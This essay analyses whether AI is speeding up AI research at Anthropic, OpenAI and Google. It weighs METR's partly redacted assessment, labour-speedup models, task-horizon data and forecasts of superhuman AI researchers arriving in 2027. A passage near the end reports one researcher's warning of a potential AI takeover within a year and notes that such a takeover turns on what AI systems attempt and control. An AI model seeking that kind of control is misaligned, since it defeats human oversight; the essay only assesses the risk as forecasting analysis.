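Anthropic would have to be very far ahead for the converted charts to be right. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, the July success rates imply that Claude Fable 5's horizon is about 3.4 times as long as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (our calculation, assuming a typical METR slope). A 33-fold gap would be almost ten times as large. Anthropic's unreleased models may be even better, but the company hasn't published success rates like OpenAI's for the tasks its researchers delegate. The best outside evidence is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving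 its models.

### What METR could see

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that they also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

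METR had far more access than outsiders normally get, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

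Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material.

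Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, since METR's staff saw the redacted evidence and endorsed the conclusion. But METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### How METR arrived at a factor of two

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed.

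The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| Comparison | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
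| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case part of the later rise is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, which would make Anthropic's trend the better guide.

The main estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Adding the most recent of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

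Naam's complaint about benchmarks applies to this result too. AECI combines scores on well-specified tasks, so it could rise twice as fast even if AI's ability to do messy research improves more slowly than that. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but people who repeat the factor of two often leave out that limit. ECI points are also not equal units of capability, so "twice as fast" partly reflects how the index is built.

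In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

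The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI, rather than computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic says in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thinks it already has.

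### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI help, such as hiring better people or buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for crediting AI with the rest are redacted.

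From these numbers, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help with research makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to $2^{0.8}$. Replacing the 2 with METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, gives $1.4^{0.8}$, or only about 1.3.

For overall AI progress to speed up by a given amount, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and faster researchers don't change that part. The rest comes from better algorithms and training methods, which we call software progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and an idea that takes an hour to write up may take a week to test.

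Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If labour doubles and nothing else changes, software progress runs $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, times as fast.

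The table gives the labour speed-up needed in this model for several rates of overall progress. We assumed that software accounts for two thirds of progress at the old rate, which reproduces results that Tadepalli reports from Greenblatt's model. In the last column, computing power for experiments grows above its trend by the same factor as labour.

| Overall pace | Labour speed-up, experiment compute on trend | Labour speed-up, experiment compute growing in step |
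|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 times | 5.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 12 times | 4 times |

These figures are probably too low because they don't account for easy ideas running out. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress initially takes a labour speed-up of about four to nine times. After a company has been finding ideas at the faster rate for some months, the remaining ones are harder to find. She thinks the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

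### The 12-fold polls

Cotra's estimate roughly matches what Anthropic's employees report. In polls on the company's Slack, they used emoji reactions to say how much the latest model had sped up their work. By October 2026, the reported speed-up had reached 12 times. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down.

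Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. He says he might be tempted to report that fivefold speed-up if asked about his productivity, though it describes one burst of work. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers. People who say they are 12 times as productive might not say they are 1,100% more productive.

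The polls may also measure a narrower kind of speed-up than the one used in the model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as AI help equivalent to having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything from coding to meetings. Somebody who writes code 12 times as fast with AI but spends half the day in discussions speeds up less than twofold overall. When Anthropic suggested a fourfold speed-up from Claude Mythos Preview, Greenblatt thought even that was very unlikely.

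Tadepalli mainly objects to what a large speed-up would imply. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

We can reproduce his numbers by adding to Greenblatt's model the assumption that the value of a team's labour grows with the square root of its size. Four times as many people then do only twice as much useful research, because they duplicate work and have to wait for one another's results. With a labour speed-up of $s$, a company would give up at most a share $1 - s^{-2}$ of its staff, or $1 - s^{-0.55/0.45}$ of its computing power, to keep AI.

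| Labour speed-up | Researchers worth giving up | Experiment compute worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 41% | 27% |
| 2 times | 75% | 57% |
| 4 times | 94% | 82% |
| 7 times | 98% | 91% |
| 12 times | 99% | 95% |

The trades lower down the table look absurd, which is fair evidence against the polls, but some of the absurdity comes from the square-root assumption. If twice the staff did twice the work, a sevenfold speed-up would be worth 86% of the researchers instead of 98%. A formula like this may also break down when a company has lost nearly all of one input, because a lab with 2% of its staff would be missing whole areas of expertise.

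### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli converts both answers into a labour speed-up of about 1.3. The agreement is mildly reassuring, because only the headcount conversion relies on the square-root assumption. In Greenblatt's model, a speed-up of that size makes overall progress 10 to 12% faster. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

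The respondents compared new agents with older ones, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. If, for example, GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the full speed-up would be about twofold. Tadepalli's comparison with the sevenfold figure is therefore somewhat unfair if Anthropic's employees took working without AI as their baseline.

The answers were also hypothetical and came from a different company. They would be poor evidence about Anthropic if its internal models were far ahead, which is the point in dispute.

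*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot experiment METR published on 30 November 2026, avoids some of these problems. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

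Everyone in the pilot had AI, so the 1.8 measures the gain from one model to a later one, much like OpenAI's question. It is higher than 1.3, but the task suited AI well because participants could measure the running time after every change and didn't have to choose a research direction.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as fast. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, but agents are known for writing too much code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

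A labour speed-up of around two or three times seems easier to defend than one of either 1.3 or 12 times. If computing power for experiments stays on trend, it would make overall progress about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, which is substantial but less than METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

### More computing power for experiments

Computing power for experiments may account for some of the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out growth in the computing power researchers use to test ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling this computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

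Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably did give its researchers more computing power. When researchers produce more ideas, each extra chip for testing them becomes more valuable, so it would be strange for a company not to add computing power when its researchers become much more productive. In his follow-up of 28 November, he calculates that such an increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Using the exponents alone gives a similar result. If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the effect on software progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44% (our arithmetic).

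Together, Tadepalli's two objections can explain a modest acceleration but not a doubling. With a labour speed-up of 1.3 and twice the usual computing power for experiments, overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast, which is the figure METR gets when it includes all developers. To double the pace with the same labour speed-up, Anthropic would have needed five to six times the computing power for experiments that its trend predicts. So anyone who accepts METR's central estimate still has to explain much of it with AI, better human ideas or very rapid growth in experiments.

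His argument about computing power is also an inference from what a sensible company would do. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic needs them for customers and for training. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, agrees that computing power matters, calling it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also writes, however, that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, which fits METR's finding about training.

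AI could also get credit for the extra experiments if Anthropic ran them only because AI had made its researchers more productive. But forecasts need to separate the two causes, because better models can raise the labour speed-up with each release, while growth in experiments depends on how quickly a company can obtain chips.

### The view from OpenAI and Google

Neither of the other companies reports close to a doubling. In September OpenAI wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It also said that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than its measures of code and experiments. People still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

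Google goes further and reports no significant end-to-end acceleration. AI could still save a lot of time on individual steps, and a small overall speed-up might not count as "significant". A 10% speed-up, about what Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey, could fit both companies' descriptions.

Tadepalli argues that Google has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If internal AI were now the main factor in who leads, Google should have been falling behind. Six months before his November essay, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were far ahead of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by November the Gemini 4 models were competitive. He concedes that Google probably still trails on internal models. Google also has its own chips and a great deal of money, which could explain its recovery regardless of how much AI is helping Anthropic. The recovery is still some evidence against the idea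 that Anthropic has a large and compounding lead.

### How agents that often fail can speed up research

Even if Anthropic's agents fail as often as OpenAI's, its research could still be running faster, because a speed-up comes from people and agents working together. A task horizon measures only what an agent finishes by itself.

In the earlier example, a researcher delegates a three-hour task whose answer takes 20 minutes to check. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, this saves about an hour on average, so the researcher gets through such tasks about 1.5 times as fast. If such tasks fill 60% of the week (an invented share) and the other work takes as long as before, the whole week's work goes about 1.3 times as fast.

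So OpenAI's success rates fit well with Tadepalli's estimate from the company's survey. A sevenfold speed-up is much harder to reconcile with either, because AI would have to remove six of every seven hours of a researcher's work, including most of the planning and judgement that OpenAI's researchers still do themselves. Naam's evidence therefore limits how large the speed-up at OpenAI can be, but it doesn't show that there is none.

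METR found a similar pattern on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour, then measured the budget above which spending on people brings better results than spending on agents. That budget was between zero and $3,000, depending on the agent. By our calculation, $3,000 of human labour buys an improvement of slightly more than 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements.

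The better agents therefore found a few easy gains and then fell behind. METR concluded that agents working alone do not have dramatic effects on progress in this contest, but that people working with agents might. A lab with thousands of small problems could use agents to get the easy gains on each one and leave the harder gains to its researchers.

### What the companies should disclose

Naam's published argument allows a reply to anyone who says that Anthropic is far ahead (this is our reconstruction). The reply is that a claim that depends on redacted evidence shouldn't outweigh OpenAI's figures, which are published, so others can scrutinize them. That is a reasonable rule for public debate but a weaker guide to what is true, because METR's staff saw the redacted evidence and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

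Naam says transparency should be the most foundational safety policy in AI. He wants companies to compete in a "race to the top" to publish what the public needs to judge AI progress for itself, and his transparency agenda starts with Anthropic.

Anthropic accepts much of this in principle. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the public needs more information, and gives figures for how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor these measures. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

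In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He proposed that labs use it to set limits on their progress until they understand their models better. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, noting that labs rarely share such data. The curve can't resolve the argument over how much AI is speeding up research, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, and a change in the curve's slope wouldn't show whether AI or people had caused it.

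The case for secrecy is strongest for research methods. If Anthropic has found ways to train better models with the same computing power, publishing them would help every competitor and speed up an industry that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is calling on to slow down. Lifland and colleagues worry that China could steal the training recipe for a highly capable model, which is a reason to limit who sees such details. But withholding information for the reason Anthropic gives also protects its commercial position, and readers can't tell which redactions were necessary for safety.

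One solution is outside inspection. METR could examine confidential data and publish a conclusion, and evaluators from several organisations could check one another's judgement. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would inform the government without revealing its contents to competitors.

Success rates by length and type of task reveal much less about how a company trains its models, and OpenAI has already published some. If Anthropic published equivalent figures and counted tasks that needed human help separately, they would be the most direct test of whether its agents are far ahead. Anthropic's measure of work that Claude "led" can't replace them, because that work may include human supervision.

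## What the gap implies for self-improving AI

AI can make research twice as fast without causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Naam made his main case against an explosion in the September essay that Noah Smith hosted, and his November essay also has a section on the subject.

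### How strong the feedback loop is

In the September essay, Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. But he argues that progress would not run away even if AI did all the research, because the feedback loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology.

A simple growth model (ours, not Naam's) shows what the strength of a loop means. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $R$ the resources a company puts into research, such as chips and staff. The growth rate of $A$ is

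$$g = R \cdot A^{\,a-b}$$

where $a$ measures how much better AI speeds up research and $b$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The strength of the loop is $a/b$, which has to reach 1 for progress to sustain itself on fixed resources. Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If $b$ is 1, each doubling of software quality then takes about 1.8 times as long as the one before, unless the company adds resources. At a strength of 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress runs away.

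If resources grow steadily, even a weak loop speeds up software progress. A loop of strength $s$ eventually makes it $1/(1-s)$ times as fast as it would be without the loop, or 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast for Naam's estimate. The AI Futures Project believes AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would take a strength of about 0.5 if software accounts for two thirds of progress. In this model, even that is about half the strength an explosion requires, though the forecasters expect AI's contribution to increase as it automates more of the research.

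Some of Naam's evidence for a weak loop comes from OpenAI. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that the company used 124 times as many tokens (small pieces of text) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. By our calculation, each doubling of tokens came with about 7% more experiments.

That is good evidence that token counts are a poor measure of progress. It is weaker evidence about the self-improvement loop, because experiments also need chips, and a shortage could have limited the number of experiments however good the agents were. The count also doesn't measure whether agents helped researchers choose better experiments.

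The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by a different method. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports their finding that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement, which suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

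Their finding of acceleration conflicts with Naam's claim, elsewhere in the September essay, that there were no signs of it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, is further evidence against that claim. But progress can accelerate without becoming a runaway process, so his conclusion about the loop could still be right.

In October, Naam addressed the idea that a company could get around diminishing returns by running millions of AI agents in parallel. He argues that adding agents mostly helps AI solve problems faster and does much less to help it solve harder ones, though he admits there are fewer experiments on this than he would like. Smith's introduction mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. But one success doesn't show how much the extra agents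 contributed.

The November essay adds OpenAI's second report, Google's data and the claim that internal horizons grew slowly from June to October. None of this directly measures the strength of the self-improvement loop. A 12-minute horizon at 80% success implies that agents need people, but it doesn't show how much faster those people work with agents. Slow growth in horizons would damage the forecasts more than a short horizon does, because the loop can strengthen only if agents take over more of the research, but the growth rate is the least certain of Naam's findings.

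### Superhuman AI research in 2027

The AI Futures Project published a very different forecast on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define the SAR milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which they call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), will arrive before 2028.

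In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. They derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from the report, a level the AI 2027 scenario reached five months later.

They used six methods to estimate when SAR will arrive:

| Method | What the forecasters extend or simulate | Date for SAR |
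|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at judging which research to pursue, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | How much of each research task AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per ECI point | How much each further point on the index adds to software research | July or December 2027 |
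| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop driven by better software | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group took its existing model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only the simulations in which AI progress was 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In half of these, SAR arrives by February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, because fewer of them then have such rapid growth.

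Davidson's model gives a date only on the assumption that a "software-only singularity" happens, in which better software drives an explosion without more chips. Naam denies that the self-improvement loop is strong enough for this. The model is therefore useful to someone who already disagrees with him, but it can't settle the disagreement.

### Which forecasts depend on task horizons

Only the AI Futures Model uses task horizons. Lifland and colleagues don't describe any of the first five methods as using them, so Naam's ratios don't apply to those methods. The fourth method uses ECI, so the doubts about whether index points are equal units do apply to it.

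The model originally relied heavily on METR's horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, AI would need to become an "Automated Coder". A company with an Automated Coder would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the horizon trend will accelerate, and the acceleration assumed can change the forecast date a great deal.

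The group therefore added two ways to set the milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up coding. Each forecaster weights the three, and the coding speed-up gets the most weight. So Naam's data directly affect one of three inputs to one of six methods.

Even for that input, the gap may not change the forecast much. A forecaster who thinks benchmark tasks are easier than real work can allow for some of the gap in advance by requiring a benchmark horizon of a year instead of a week before counting AI as an Automated Coder. Without any allowance, a 33-fold gap would delay the date by about a year and a half.

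The coding method starts from today's speed-up, $u_0$. It assumes that $u - 1$, the part of the speed-up above normal human speed, doubles every $T$ months until the speed-up reaches the level $u_{AC}$ of an Automated Coder. The wait is

$$T \log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives a wait of about 21 months from August 2026, ending in spring 2028. If AI was making coding only 1.3 times as fast in August, the wait is 30 months. If the starting value was right but the doubling time is eight months, it is 34 months. (The dates and alternatives are our calculations from the simple formula; the full model includes other factors.)

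This method could be off by years even if every task horizon were accurate, and agents don't need to complete many long tasks alone for it to be right. Better measurements of how much faster people work with AI, taken the same way every few months, would be a stronger test of it than Naam's ratios.

Some older forecasts do depend on horizons. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to reach 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and unlikely to get from there to full automation of AI research in the time left. Naam's data matter a lot to forecasts like this. By our calculation, an 80% horizon that doubles every 3.6 months from October 2026 would reach a working month in early 2028 if it starts at 6.6 hours, and in late 2029 if it starts at 12 minutes.

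### How far to trust the forecast

The November forecast has weaknesses largely unrelated to Naam's argument. Most of its methods draw on Anthropic's figures or METR's interpretation of them, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. The labour method extrapolates from the staff's own reports of how much AI helps them, which the forecasters acknowledge may be too optimistic. They also say they published quickly because of the urgency, but think any errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

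In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. The group responded by looking for errors in the model, but an observation this surprising may also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, and if AI accounted for 80% of that, the part due to AI would be about 1.2 (our calculation). That figure would have been much less surprising under the August model.

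The group's grading of AI 2027 had also changed direction within three months. In August, the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, with AI's contribution to research well behind the other measures. By November, it considered that contribution five months ahead of schedule. AI did improve over those months, but much of the change in grading probably comes from METR's new evidence about a single company.

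Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees an even more immediate danger, a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano gave three days of talks on the subject and discussed it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

The word "potential" matters here because Christiano is describing a risk, and a person can take a risk seriously without thinking it the most likely outcome. Task horizons are also a poor guide to that risk, because a takeover depends on what AI systems try to do and what people let them control, as well as on how much work they can finish alone. Still, a takeover within a year would presumably require AI far more capable than the agents in OpenAI's October data, so Naam's figures are some evidence against Christiano's dates.

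Mowshowitz expects faster progress in 2027 than in earlier years, but he worries that some people are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

### Whether the hardest step sets the pace

OpenAI's agents can speed up research by doing many short tasks under human direction. The limit on the speed-up depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI takes over a share $f$ of it and does that share instantly, research goes at most

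$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. AI would have to take over at least 41% of the work to make research 1.7 times as fast, 90% to make it ten times as fast, and 99% to make it a hundred times as fast.

A company could plausibly save 41% of its working time with agents that fail often and need correction. It couldn't save 99% that way, because people would spend far more than 1% of the old working time on corrections. Naam's data are therefore compatible with the speed-up that the AI Futures Project thinks AI provides today. They count against the forecast only if agents remain this dependent on people through 2027.

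The formula also implies, more worryingly for sceptics, that research could accelerate sharply just when the share of automated work appears to be levelling off. A rise in AI's share from 90% to 95% seems a small gain, but it halves the work left for people, which doubles the limit on how fast research can go. A further rise to 97.5% doubles the limit again.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the human share will keep shrinking like this. In a September Substack note, posted as aisnakeoil, he treats delegating a task, automating a task, automating a whole process and speeding up progress as separate steps, none of which guarantees the next. RSI and an intelligence explosion are further steps. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise.

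Anthropic had published a chart that sorts its research tasks by level of automation, and Narayanan notes that the highest level was still at 0%. But his argument doesn't depend on agents' current limitations in creativity and judgment, which he says they may soon overcome. If his argument is right, people would still set the pace of research even after AI passed every test METR might devise.

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people thought that once AI could write nearly all the code, output would soar and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since basically reached that point, but they ship software moderately faster and still need engineers. It is unclear whether users are much better off.

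An AI company may be able to go further, because its researchers can often measure within hours whether a change made a model better, while ordinary software firms have to work out what customers want. Narayanan would answer that a measure can improve without real progress. He points out that individual scientists have become more productive even as science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models end up with similar ideas. If this happened at an AI company, it might go unnoticed for some time.

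Researchers can also work around a step that AI does poorly instead of waiting for AI to master it. If agents are bad at choosing which idea to test but can run each test with little compute, a company can try ten ideas where it used to choose one. This works best for small experiments and doesn't work when each test needs a large share of the company's chips.

Training also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, argues that the length of each round of improvement is crucial, and that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the rounds can't get any shorter. Suppose a company spends three months on research for a new model and three months training it (invented figures). Infinitely fast AI researchers would only halve the cycle, unless they also found ways to shorten training.

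The AI Futures Project took this into account in August. Its forecasting model had assumed that a company could use new algorithms without retraining its AI models, and correcting this made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also adjusted for unforeseen delays by making the path from Automated Coder to TED-AI last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

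### From AI research to other work

An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still be bad at running a hospital or editing a film. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman research ability to lead to these other abilities fairly soon, since it gives TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving in the same year as SAR.

Tadepalli thinks this step deserves more attention. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but believe that something outside that research, such as a lack of data from other fields, will then hold AI back. METR's report on Anthropic is about automating AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about what follows. Tadepalli finds it plausible that fuzzy tasks will be a bottleneck, but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to take a side.

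Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised a related worry in August, that the group's model implicitly assumes data will improve in proportion to algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would push his forecasts somewhat later, at least if AI can't fully rely on synthetic (AI-generated) training data.

Patel (2026) makes the opposite case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He writes that AI as good as the best humans at AI research is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

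*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) compares AI research with mathematics. AI became very good at mathematics within a few years because a computer could check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. According to Patel, AI research also has checkable measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

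Patel argues that improvements in AI research spread to other abilities because learning algorithms are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use these models in many fields.

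He also has an answer to the problem of data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated better synthetic data. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so AIs that do research presumably could too.

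This reply is strong where the data already exist and only need sorting, but weaker for skills that people rarely write down, such as knowing when a client has changed their mind. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That earlier progress improved AI at nearly everything but left it far better at mathematics than at office work, and another jump of the same size might do so again.

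In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree with the forecasters that AI will keep improving quickly and could transform society. Measuring RSI is the first item on the research agenda of their new organisation, STABL. But they complain that most tests of progress towards RSI use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

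Showing that the gap exists is easier than showing that it is growing. In CRUX, which Kapoor and Narayanan worked on, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. STABL plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models but has not yet done so. If the agents still fail in the same way after another year of rapid progress on benchmarks, Tadepalli's doubt will look much more justified.

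Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to limit how quickly AI changes society. For example, AI might discover drugs faster, but a clinical trial still takes years. This is separate from RSI, because an AI company doesn't need a clinical trial to train its next model. AI could therefore improve very rapidly inside a few companies while hospitals changed slowly.

### Replies to Naam and the limits of scepticism

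By early December 2026, no leading forecaster appeared to have published a direct reply to Naam's November essay. He did get criticism, and he answered three objections in an addendum. The forecasters' existing work suggests they might respond that most of their methods don't use task horizons, and that people working with agents can speed up research even when the agents often fail.

Patel came close to this argument on 24 November, when he answered readers who objected to his essay. One, who uses AI at work every day, said he was not seeing anything like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and said he had spent a year and a half arguing that its inability to learn on the job makes it less productive. He thinks superintelligence could follow anyway, because AI only has to become very good at AI research first. This view is compatible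 with all of Naam's evidence about messy work, except where that work is AI research. OpenAI measured messy AI research, which is a problem for Patel's view.

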